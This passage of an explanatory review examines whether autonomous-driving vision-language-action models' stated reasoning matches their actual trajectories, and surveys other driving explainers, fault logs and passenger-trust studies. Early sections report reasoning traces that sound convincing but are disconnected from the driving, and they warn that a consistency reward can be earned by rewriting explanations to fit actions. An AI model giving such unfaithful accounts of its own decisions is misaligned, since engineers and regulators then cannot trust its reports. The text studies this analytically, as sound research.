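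The team also tried rewarding only good reasoning, as judged by another AI model. The average reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so the traces became more convincing but less connected to the driving. Rewarding both reasoning and consistency raised consistency to 0.85 and kept the reasoning score at 4.5. The 0.85 is somewhat flattering, since it measures what the training rewarded.

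Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), a Stanford-led team, argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that this kind of agreement is too weak a test. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. An annotator compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on 200 scenes. The later version's trajectories were often better even where its reasoning was no better or was worse.

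Their definition of faithfulness splits the trace into a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification (*z*₂) and a named manoeuvre (*z*₃), such as "yield" or "turn right". In a faithful model, each part follows from the one before, and the trajectory follows from the manoeuvre. If someone overwrites the manoeuvre with a different one, *z*₃′, the result must satisfy

*p*(*a* | do(*z*₃ = *z*₃′), *o*, *z*₁, *z*₂) = *p*(*a* | *z*₃′)

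The term "do" marks a deliberate change to the manoeuvre. The trajectory then depends only on the new manoeuvre, so replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" has to produce a right turn, whatever the cameras show.

No usable car could meet this standard literally, because the word "stop" doesn't specify where the stop line is. In a more practical version, the text would determine the manoeuvre and the images would determine the details.

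Checking the definition requires interventions, which are hard to build into training. Foutter and colleagues therefore train on five consistency checks instead. Each check *R* between an earlier item *u* and a later item *v* is 1 if they fit together and 0 if they don't, and the trace passes only if the product is 1:

*F* = Π *R*(*u*, *v*)

The table shows the share of outputs that passed each check on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after four kinds of training on American data.

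| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for trajectory alone | Also rewarded for matching expert traces | Also rewarded for the five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the description fit the images? | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Does the justification fit the description? | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Does the manoeuvre fit the justification? | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
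| Does the trajectory fit the manoeuvre? | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Does the trajectory fit the justification? | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

The reward for the five checks came from Pinocchio, a small model that the team trained to imitate consistency judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check, and Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent against new labels. The planner trained with Pinocchio lost little accuracy, with an average displacement error of 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 metres for training on trajectories alone. However, Gemini also produced the final scores in the table, so some of the gain may come from the planner learning to match Gemini's judgements.

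With a perfect judge, a model that met the strict definition would pass all five checks, because each part would follow from the last. Failing a check is therefore evidence against faithfulness, but passing is weaker evidence for it. In the steam case, a model could settle on braking in its internal values before writing that an object blocks the lane and the car should stop. If it then braked because of those internal values, its trajectory would still fit its words perfectly, and it would fail the check against the images only if the judge recognised the steam. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is why they call consistency necessary but not sufficient. Rewarding consistency may even hide the problem, since a model can earn the reward by changing its explanation to fit its trajectory.

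The team also used Gemini to add fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is only two scenes, though the paper presents it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The planner's reasoning responded to the hazard in 18.2 per cent of scenes and its trajectory did in 31.8 per cent. If the two were independent, both would respond in about four scenes, so five is little evidence of a connection.

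### Rewriting the trace

A more direct test is to change the words and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, published in October 2026. They contrast this with earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained models with and without reasoning text and found that planning could stay strong without it. That work compared differently trained models, so it could not show whether a given model used its own text.

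The four models, AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, connect text to action in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its actions as one sequence of tokens. ORION passes its planner a numerical summary instead of the text. The KAIST team left out a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't receive the generated reasoning, so rewriting the text couldn't change its actions.

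For each scene, the researchers let the model write its trace, replaced it with an edited version, and had the model plan again with the same images and settings. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Swap** inserts a decision from another scene.
- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
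- **Negate** reverses the decision with a fixed template.

Even a harmless rewording can shift a model's output a little. The team therefore also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. For edit *T* in scene *s*, the paired effect is

Δ_T(*s*) = *D*(*a*_T(*s*), *a*_self(*s*)) − *D*(*a*_para(*s*), *a*_self(*s*))

Here *a*_self is the trajectory that follows the model's own trace, *a*_T the one after the edit, *a*_para the one after the paraphrase, and *D* the average distance between two trajectories. If the edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved.

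The table gives the average results in metres. DriveLM supplied 799 test scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset, supplied 349.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
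| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler had an average effect of 15.65 per cent of the camera response, compared with only 3.26 per cent for changing its meaning. The "mistake" edit moved ORION's path slightly less than a harmless paraphrase did. The larger effect of deletion does not necessarily mean that these models use their reasoning, because an empty or garbled trace may disturb a model simply by being unlike its usual input.

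Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting the text had almost no effect, but all three changes to its meaning had an effect, the largest reaching 19.46 per cent of the camera response. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of the three. The reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received may have strengthened the link between words and path. It is the only difference between the two models that the KAIST team mentions, but NVIDIA (2026) also lists a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and support for navigation guidance among the features of version 1.5, and either could have contributed.

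It is hard to say whether 19.46 per cent is a lot, because blanking the cameras shows how the model responds without camera images, not how far the path should move if the model followed the new text. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. If it followed an edit from "keep speed" to "stop" and braked at 2 metres per second squared, it would stop after 25 metres, moving the endpoint by 39 metres. Following an edit from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move the path by only a metre. The "mistake" edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint by an average of 2.09 metres, after subtracting the shift caused by a paraphrase. That would be enough for a nudge but far too little for a stop, and the average includes both kinds of edit.

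Tests that give a model false text can also be hard to interpret. If the cameras show a red light and a researcher changes the reasoning trace to read that the way is clear, a good driving system should still stop, so ignoring the text would be a sign of robustness. A fairer test would use scenes that leave the choice open, such as an obstacle that the car could pass on either side, and check whether the text determines which side it takes.

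In a more extreme experiment, the benchmark paper *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) took one scene in which a car accelerates through a green light and replaced the model's reasoning trace with five incompatible ones. These called for caution near a pedestrian, an emergency stop, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The test was then repeated with the cameras, the car's motion history or both hidden from the model.

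OpenREAD, a driving VLA, produced much the same path for all five traces when it had the images. Its paths began to spread out when the researchers hid the images, and spread further when they hid the motion history too. The text could therefore affect its path, but only when nothing in the images contradicted the text. Alpamayo-1.5 produced nearly the same path in every condition, even with both inputs hidden. Chembu and colleagues call the reasoning "functionally decorative" on this evidence. For Alpamayo-1.5, that conclusion goes too far. A test on one scene can show that the model sometimes ignores its text, but not that it always does, and the KAIST edits had a measurable effect on the same model across 349 events.

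### Naming the right object

Even if the words have little effect on the path, they could still name the object that caused it. The KAIST team tested this by editing the camera images to remove the object that each trace gave as its reason. The team used the erasing program that five people rated highest of three, with an average of 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also removes shadows and reflections. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

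When the models ran again on the edited images, none of the new traces cited the missing object. This shows that the text responds to the scene and doesn't just repeat common phrases. But a captioning program with no connection to the steering would pass the same test.

The trajectories did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the trace changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The KAIST team checked all the outputs by hand and reports that such mismatches occur, but gives no rate.

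CausalDriveBench approaches the same question from the other side, by labelling which objects a good explanation ought to name. It sorts what is visible into three groups:

- An **active** object affects the car now. Removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- A **dormant** object has no effect yet, but could have one after a single realistic change within half a second.
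- A **distractor** is visible but has no plausible way to affect the car.

In the steam case, the plume was active. The woman at the bus stop was dormant if one step would have put her in the car's path, and a distractor if she stood too far back for that. Either way, a reasoning trace that gave her as the reason for the car's behavior would have been wrong.

Chembu and colleagues created 7,285 questions about 850 recorded street scenes. Some ask the model to pick out the distractors, and others ask what would happen if a light turned red or a car were gone. An AI model drafted the labels, and people reviewed them and corrected 46 per cent. A later check of 365 questions found three errors in the answer key.

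The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 45.8 per cent. The best driving VLA, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, far below the general model from the same family that it builds on. Chembu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA's consistency reward caused the low score, since it may teach the model to reason only in ways that fit typical driving. This remains a guess, because they compared three models without retraining any of them. Scores below chance also suggest formatting problems, because any unreadable answer was counted as wrong.

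These scores show that driving models are often poor at distinguishing what matters from what is merely visible, which is a reason to doubt the objects they name. But like scores on BDD-OIA, they measure agreement with labels, not whether a trace is faithful. The labels here describe what influenced the human driver in the recording.

Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's score on the questions and the accuracy of its trajectories (*r* = −0.1), and they conclude that language and driving are "statistically decoupled". With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether the words and the trajectory are connected within a single model.

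### Stated direction and actual direction

For the last KAIST test, which required no edits, the researchers took every trace that specified a move left or right and checked which side of the car's starting line the planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
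| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | Not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's words matched its direction more than nine times out of ten, but editing the words to change their meaning hardly changed the car's path. This is probably because the words and the path share a cause, the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives along with the images. An instruction to turn left can produce both the words "turn left" and a left turn, so the words can match the turn without causing it.

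A trace can therefore be accurate without determining what the car does. Such a trace may be enough for a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next. An engineer who reads that the car turned because of a parked van needs more, since the match in direction confirms the turn but not the reason for it. The match may also fail in unusual scenes, where the images could affect the text and the path differently.

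The Alpamayo results look much worse, no better than chance. The KAIST team takes them as evidence that the models' actions contradict their words, but the measure may be flawed. Alpamayo's traces often include a nudge, which *Alpamayo-R1* defines as a temporary shift to leave more room around an obstacle. The planned path covers 6.4 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, and by then the car may be back in the middle of its lane, in which case the path's endpoint would not show a correct nudge.

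Curves make this worse, because the model gives positions relative to the direction the car points at the start. On a bend with radius *r*, a car that follows the road for 64 metres ends up about 64²/(2*r*) metres to one side. For a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, that is about 2 metres. If the car nudges half a metre to the right and stays there, its path still ends about 1.5 metres to the left, which the test counts as a contradiction. AutoVLA's figures are less sensitive to this, since its "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended 7 metres apart, which suggests real turns.

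The figure of 71 in 155 therefore isn't good evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning contradicts its driving. Measuring the distance from the centre of the lane along the whole path would show whether it does. NVIDIA's own consistency check, which includes steering along the way, found 62 per cent agreement before reinforcement learning and 85 per cent after, but it used a smaller model and also counted speed.

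The results of the text edits hold up better. They compare two paths in the same scene, so a bend in the road affects both equally, and a shared cause can't produce a difference when the images and instructions stay the same. Neither objection therefore undermines the finding that AutoVLA and ORION respond little to changed meaning, or that Alpamayo-1.5 responds more. The nudge that changed sides in the text but not on the road also holds up, because it compares two paths on one road, though it is a single example. It remains unclear how much the words matter when they agree with the images, as they normally do, because every edit that changed the decision risked making the words contradict the images.

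## How are braking, steering, faults and backup systems explained?

Heat maps, concept values and reasoning traces can at best explain the trajectory that a planner or end-to-end model chose, but the brakes may be responding to another command. An emergency braking function can override the planner when an object is too close. A fault response can slow the car when a sensor fails, a remote operator can tell it to pull over, and a safety driver can press the brake pedal. Motional found that a backup system did the braking in the CW-Net cyclist test.

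### Finding the source of a command

An engineer could find the source using a log like the invented one below. The car starts at 50 km/h. The brakes follow the active request with the highest priority, where 1 is the highest.

| Seconds after 21:04 | Sender | Request | Priority | In response to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | Remote operator | Pull in after the junction | None | Blocked road ahead | Passed to planner |
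| 7.1 | Planner | Slow at 1 m/s² | 4 | Remote instruction at 7.0 | Applied |
| 7.6 | Fault response | Slow at 2.5 m/s² | 3 | No radar data since 7.1 | Applied, replaces planner |
| 8.2 | Emergency braking | Brake at 8 m/s² | 1 | Object 12 m ahead | Applied, replaces fault response |
| 8.5 | Safety driver | Brake at 4 m/s² | 2 | Pedal pressed | Not applied |

The passenger feels a hard stop that begins at 8.2 seconds. Software that read only the planner's output would attribute the stop to the car pulling in, which had stopped being the reason 0.6 seconds earlier. Without the "in response to" column, it would also look as if the planner had initiated the gentle braking at 7.1 seconds.

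An engineer can replay the log with one request removed. The hard stop still happens without the planner's request, but without the emergency request the car slows gently until the driver's pedal takes effect. The emergency function therefore caused the hard braking, although the car would have slowed without it.

Commands also have to be compared with what the car did. By 8.2 seconds the car has slowed to 43 km/h, and braking at 8 m/s² it needs about 9 metres to stop, which leaves 3 metres to spare. If the road is wet and allows only 5 m/s², it needs 14 metres and hits the object. The commands up to that point would be the same in both cases, so the log also needs measured wheel speeds.

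The priorities themselves can be wrong. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers repairs to the order of integration rules, which combine the outputs of different functions. If someone had ranked the fault response above emergency braking, the car in the invented example would have kept slowing at 2.5 m/s² and hit the object, even though both functions' requests were sensible.

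Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, gives a log summary of a skid that separates the human's braking from the car's. The operator brakes with a value of 0.35, and 0.06 seconds later the driver assistance brakes with a value of 0.4. About 3.4 seconds after that, the operator brakes at 0.90 and a wheel monitor reports a skid. The summary includes both sources of braking but not which value the brakes followed or why the assistance braked, so readers can't tell from it how much each contributed.

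### From wheel speeds to sentences

Gilpin's thesis grew out of an MIT project on cars that people and software drive together. In *The Car Can Explain!*, Sussman and Kagal describe the project's method, which is to work out what happened from the vehicle's log and then use models of the car to explain why.

For the first step, Gilpin used a simulated car that recorded nine kinds of reading every 0.005 seconds. Software smooths the readings and detects edges, the moments when something changes, such as the start of braking. It then compares the intervals between edges using a fixed set of relations, including "before", "overlaps" and "during". A turn during braking is worth a closer look because it can cause a skid.

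The second step replaces most numbers with "increasing", "decreasing", "no change" or "unknown", then applies rules about the car's parts to these labels. For instance, a tyre with low pressure has a smaller rolling radius, so it turns faster. Many rules work in only one direction. Pressing the brake pads slows a wheel, but a slowing wheel doesn't prove that anyone braked, since the car could be going uphill.

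Skids need some physics. The greatest force a tyre can exert on the road is roughly

*F* = μ*N*

where *N* is the load on the tyre and μ is the friction coefficient, which is lower on a slippery surface. Braking shifts load to the front wheels, so the rear tyres lose grip first and the back of the car slides out. For a simulated skid of this kind, Gilpin's program reported that the rear wheels had lost traction, that the load on both had fallen, and that this agreed with the accelerometers.

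The program's claim that the load "must have" decreased because friction did is too strong. On ice, μ drops and a tyre can slide under its full load. Gilpin acknowledges that the physical and mechanical models are separate, so the program can't use them together to determine whether the brakes or a hill slowed the car, and that all the data came from simulation.

The same reasoning helps with the log line in which the front wheels turn at 81.83 km/h and the rear wheels at 24.24 km/h. If the front wheels match the car's speed, the rear wheels are slipping by (81.83 − 24.24) / 81.83, or 70 per cent, which means they have almost locked. If the rear wheels match it, the front wheels are spinning. Brake pressure, throttle and acceleration should show which is happening. If they fit neither case, a faulty sensor is the better explanation. In the first case, a readable message might be "Rear wheels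 sliding under heavy braking".

### Omeiza's tree-based explainer

Writing rules by hand takes expertise and time. Omeiza instead trained decision trees, which split cases by one condition after another, and turned the conditions into sentences. One version deals with collision risk and uses speeds, accelerations, distances and turning rates. Among its inputs is the time to collision, in its simplest form

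*T* = −*d* / *ḋ*

where *d* is the gap to another road user and *ḋ* is how fast the gap is changing. A gap of 20 metres that closes at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. A second input allows for acceleration: if the closing speed also rises by 2 metres per second every second, the time falls to 2.6 seconds.

The version for driving actions has more steps. Suppose it has to explain the braking on the night of the steam. All the numbers in this example are invented.

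1. A random forest, a set of many trees that vote, predicts "stop" from what is in each lane, the traffic light and the planned next action. In this example it also receives speed and distance.
2. The explainer keeps the trees that voted "stop" and picks the one whose path contains the conditions that recur most often.
3. It follows that tree's path and merges repeated conditions. "Object closer than 40 metres" and "object closer than 30 metres" become "closer than 30 metres". The path also contains "speed above 20 km/h".
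4. A method called Tree SHAP scores each input by how much it changes the prediction, averaged over the possible combinations of the other inputs. The distance scores 0.40 and the speed 0.10. The explainer keeps the top condition and any that score more than half as much, so it drops the speed.
5. A template turns the remainder into "Stopping because an object is less than 30 metres ahead".
6. For a "what if" answer, the explainer finds the nearest endpoint in the tree with a different action and reverses the condition where the two paths split. The result is "If the object were 30 to 40 metres ahead, the car would keep moving".

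The explainer also reports how mixed the training examples at the endpoint were, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of examples with action *i*. If 18 of 20 examples were stops and two were moves, *H* is 0.47. An even split between two actions gives an *H* of 1. A lower *H* is supposed to mean a more reliable explanation.

Omeiza asked 20 people with UK driving licences to rate explanations for 12 short videos. On average, 14 of them marked the explanation of a stop as correct, but only about two did for a lane change to the right. In one example, the forest model misclassified such a lane change as driving straight on, and the explainer gave a reason for that instead.

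The entropy score did not reliably indicate these failures. Low-entropy explanations were closer to the reference explanations for stops and right lane changes, but further from them for moves and left lane changes. The forest's accuracy of 75 per cent may also overstate its performance, because Omeiza drew the training and test frames at random from the same recordings, so near-identical frames from one manoeuvre could have ended up in both.

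A more basic problem is that a driving instructor, not a driving system, drove the car in the recordings. Omeiza argues that the method would transfer to automated cars and calls the explanations "approximate" because the forest only imitates the driver. The forest also has no input for an emergency function or a sensor fault, so for the invented log above it could only attribute the effects of the radar failure to traffic.

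The collision-risk version is arguably more faithful because it explains the forest's own prediction. In one case, the forest predicted a risk of 0.49, and the "what if" explanation listed a higher speed for the other vehicle as one condition for a risk below 0.3. Omeiza raised that speed to 7 metres per second, and the predicted risk fell to 0.26. But the explanation describes only one tree, while the prediction comes from many. When Omeiza trained a single tree to predict risk one second ahead, it accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in risk, compared with 92 per cent for a forest. The explanations also contain raw variable names and decimals that only an engineer could use.

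### Subsystems that give reasons to each other

Gilpin's later chapters describe explanations used inside the car. In *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin calls them an "internal debugging language". Each subsystem gives reasons for its output in a shared format, and a higher component checks these reasons for contradictions.

A monitor around each subsystem compares the output with common-sense rules and passes on a judgement with its reasons. A component called the synthesiser then settles disagreements using a list of priorities, from passenger safety, through how safe passengers feel and their comfort, to efficiency. Gilpin implemented only passenger safety. Its central rule defines a threat:

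threat(*x*) ⇔ moving(*x*) ∧ near(*x*) ∧ large(*x*)

Gilpin tried this on a simulation of the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. In the real crash, the car's software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. The camera monitor flagged these labels as unreasonable because one object can't be all three. The lidar monitor reported a large moving object, and the controls monitor reported that the car was travelling fast and straight. The synthesiser gave more weight to the lidar and recommended swerving and slowing down.

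This shows that the logic works on a crash whose cause was already known. The simulator couldn't show a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data by hand and supplied the changing camera labels. The car also had a problem besides contradictory perception. About 1.3 seconds before the impact, the real system determined that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control. A synthesiser could have helped only if it had flagged the threat sooner and had some control over the brakes.

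The threat rule would also fail on the steam. A drifting plume is near, large and moving, so if the camera labels kept changing, the synthesiser would discount them and recommend braking. The car would still stop unnecessarily, but it would now give a plausible reason, and an engineer would find the disagreement in the log. The rule would also miss a broken-down lorry, because it only counts moving objects as threats.

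For a larger test, Gilpin took 18,538 labelled objects from nuScenes, a set of recorded street scenes, and corrupted about half of them by swapping their labels or changing their sizes. The table shows the results as shares of all objects, averaged over ten runs.

| Way of settling disagreements | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: report every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
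| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Put passenger safety first | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety rule missed far fewer errors, but its false alarms would be a burden in ordinary driving. It raised false alarms on 4.8 per cent of all objects, which is almost one in ten of the correct ones if half of the objects were correct. If only 10 in 1,000 objects had errors and the rates stayed the same, the monitors would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 95 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten warnings would be wrong. The test also covered only object labels and sizes, not faults in the brakes or steering.

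### When the car is wrong about where it is

A car can brake correctly for a stop line that is in the wrong place on its map. In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues found little research on explaining localisation. They proposed sending the car's position error to an operations centre, with an alarm that could lead to safe parking if the error grew too large. Research from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about measuring such errors and making systems tolerate them, but some of it could support explanations.

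According to *D2HDMap* (2026), even small errors in position or heading can misalign stored map data with the car. Geometrically, a heading error of one degree moves a point 50 metres ahead about 0.9 metres to the side, enough to put a lane marking in the wrong part of the lane.

*NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a system that maps the road in detail with help from a coarse navigation map. When the researchers gave it navigation maps of random places, which might not contain a nearby road, its accuracy score fell from 26.6 to 20.1 per cent. Maps from other real driving locations lowered the score further, to 17.8 per cent, presumably because they looked believable. After training with some wrong maps, the system scored 24.7 per cent with the right map and 24.0 per cent with the wrong one.

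That tolerance helps the car drive but complicates explanation. If the drawn map looks much the same with or without a position error, nobody can detect the error from it, and the fault may go unnoticed until the car needs the navigation map. The localisation software itself therefore has to issue the warning.

*U-ViLAR* (2025) describes a localisation system that estimates its own uncertainty, which could be used to produce such warnings. On one recorded drive, its uncertainty about the position along the road was much higher where the error was larger and less stable. In another example, it mistook a kerb that curved left for a straight one, and its uncertainty was highest there. A car could use this estimate to report "Slowing because my position along the road is uncertain", but the message would be faithful only if the uncertainty had changed the plan. These examples don't show how often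 the system gives a wrong position with low uncertainty, in which case no warning would appear.

### Sensor faults and handovers

A radar that stops sending data is easy to report. In the invented log, "No data from the front radar for half a second, so the car is slowing" is faithful and short, but it doesn't explain why the data stopped. The cause could be a loose cable or a software crash. A radar that keeps sending wrong distances is harder to catch because each message looks normal. Detecting the error requires conflicting data from another sensor, as in Gilpin's design.

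*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* distinguishes finding the faulty part from explaining how the fault led to a failure. The explanations it reviews often describe a failure moment by moment. One account of a crash by an autonomous race car combines perception outputs, planner decisions, the car's movement and the conditions around it. A timeline is useful for explaining faults because the first error may occur seconds before the visible failure.

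Recent explanation tools don't always cover faults, even when they have access to the right data. *XAI-Interpreter* (Ünal, Öksüz and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated system whose monitoring module connects to every layer, from the sensors to the controls, but its explanations consist of heat maps and attention scores for nearby objects. Those scores come from PlanT, whose successor often gave high attention to cars that didn't affect its plan.

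If the car can't continue safely, it may ask a person to take over. The evidence on how to word this request is thin and fairly old. Omeiza and colleagues describe a study in which interface designers rode in a driving simulator while hidden operators controlled the car. The participants wanted a clear alert at the exact moment control changed, and they accepted slow answers to other requests as long as the answers were right. A sensible message would therefore start with the action, such as "Take the wheel now", and explain the cause, such as a failed radar, later. It should also make clear whether the person has to steer, brake or both, because a fault may leave some functions working.

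### Traffic law as a source of reasons

When a car waits at an empty junction, the reason may be a road rule rather than an object. Omeiza's basic form of explanation includes the action, what the car observed and the road rule: "The car stopped because the light is red and drivers must wait at a red light."

To use such rules automatically, someone has to translate the law into conditions that software can check. A simple version might be

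red light ∧ before the stop line → do not cross the line

A reasoning engine applies the rule to the current facts and records which facts triggered it. The same engine can check a planned trajectory before the car follows it and reject one that would break the law. Unlike a heat map, the record includes a specific rule that a regulator can look up.

Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, describes a commercial system of this kind from Ignite, a software venture of the car supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies. According to the article, the partners have demonstrated software that turns traffic legislation into rules and continuously checks whether the car follows them, with the promise of "deterministic evidence explaining why an autonomous vehicle made every decision".

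A rule check can establish whether an action was legal, but it can't establish why the car took it, so it delivers less than promised. The check is "deterministic" in the sense that the same facts and rules always give the same verdict. If a learned planner stops at a red light only because the van in front has stopped, the rule engine will still report that the car obeyed the signal. The rule caused the stop only if the engine rejected a plan to drive on or the planner itself used the rule. An engineer could test this by switching the rule off and replaying the scene.

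A rule engine also depends on perception. When the Tesla misread a taped speed sign, its acceleration would have passed a check against the detected limit. The law is often vague, too. If it requires a "safe distance", a programmer has to choose a number of metres, and an explanation that presents this number as the law would be misleading. Rules can also conflict, for example when a car can pass a broken-down van only by crossing a solid line. The engine then needs an order of priority, and a faithful explanation would have to name both the rule the car followed and the one it broke.

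## Do explanations help passengers and safety drivers?

An accurate message about a failed radar may not help the person who hears it, and it can make that person's job harder. Researchers judge such messages by several outcomes, and a message can improve one while making another worse.

| Outcome | Usual measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings, often from 1 to 7 | Whether the car deserves it |
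| Perceived safety | Ratings of how safe the ride felt | Whether the ride was safe |
| Comfort | Ratings of anxiety or interruption | Whether the person would notice a fault |
| Workload | Ratings of mental effort | Whether the person spent the spare attention on the road |
| Prediction | Questions about what the car will do next | Whether the person could act on the answer in time |
| Takeover quality | Reaction time and control of the car after a handover | Whether the person saw the need to take over without a request |

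Prediction and takeover quality concern what a person can do, while the other four measures mostly record how the person feels. The online studies of CW-Net measured prediction, but research on passengers relies heavily on questionnaires about feelings.

### Why more trust can mean less safety

Researchers call trust in a car "calibrated" when it matches how well the car performs. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* warns that high trust might reduce a driver's attention, and that overtrust might lead to accidents when the driver has to take over.

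Suppose a test car mishandles 10 in every 10,000 encounters with cyclists. A wary safety driver catches nine of those errors, while one who has heard repeated reassuring messages catches six. The second driver would rate the ride higher, even though uncaught errors rise from one to four with the same car.

A passenger in a driverless taxi usually cannot take over the driving, so overtrust has less effect on each journey. It still affects whether they get in and whether they ask the car to stop when something looks wrong. More trust benefits the passenger only if the car is at least as safe as they think.

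Messages that reveal a weakness can therefore be useful even if they lower the ratings. The same review describes a takeover study in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once the car clearly showed its limitations.

### What the car does and why it does it

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) reports an influential early experiment in which drivers in a simulator heard a spoken message before the car braked automatically. The message gave the action ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers preferred the reason alone and drove better with it, while the action alone led to poor driving. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so measuring only feelings would have missed the safety benefit of combining them.

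Later results are mixed. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that explanations have not always increased people's trust in automated cars or their preference for them. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, concluded from on-road research that passengers need to know what the vehicle is doing rather than why.

The two groups of people had different jobs, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Koo's. Koo's drivers had to control the car, so a warning about an obstacle helped them steer or brake, while the passengers had nothing to control. The studies also use different terms. Kim and Kim found that displays of what the car perceives worked better than attention heat maps, and "Obstacle ahead", which Koo and colleagues classed as a reason, also reports something the car perceives. Both results are consistent with people wanting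 to know what the car has noticed.

### Detail and errors in a driving simulator

A specific message can reveal mistakes that a vague one hides. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested how passengers react when this happens. The 39 participants, aged 18 to 59, wore a virtual-reality headset and took three simulated rides of roughly four to five minutes each. A voice announced objects on the road and explained the car's actions.

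On one ride the messages were vague. They referred to pedestrians as "road users", to anything else that moved as a "vehicle", and to traffic lights as "traffic signs", without giving their colour. The other two rides had specific messages, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", which the researchers edited to include the kinds of mistakes real recognition software makes. On the ride with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, one of the 22 messages was wrong, describing a car as a van. On the ride with 50 per cent, 12 of the 24 were wrong, and some mixed up pedestrians and cyclists or described a green light as switched off. The car drove correctly on all three rides, so passengers could learn of the errors only from the messages.

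The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and the average number of times participants pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague messages | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

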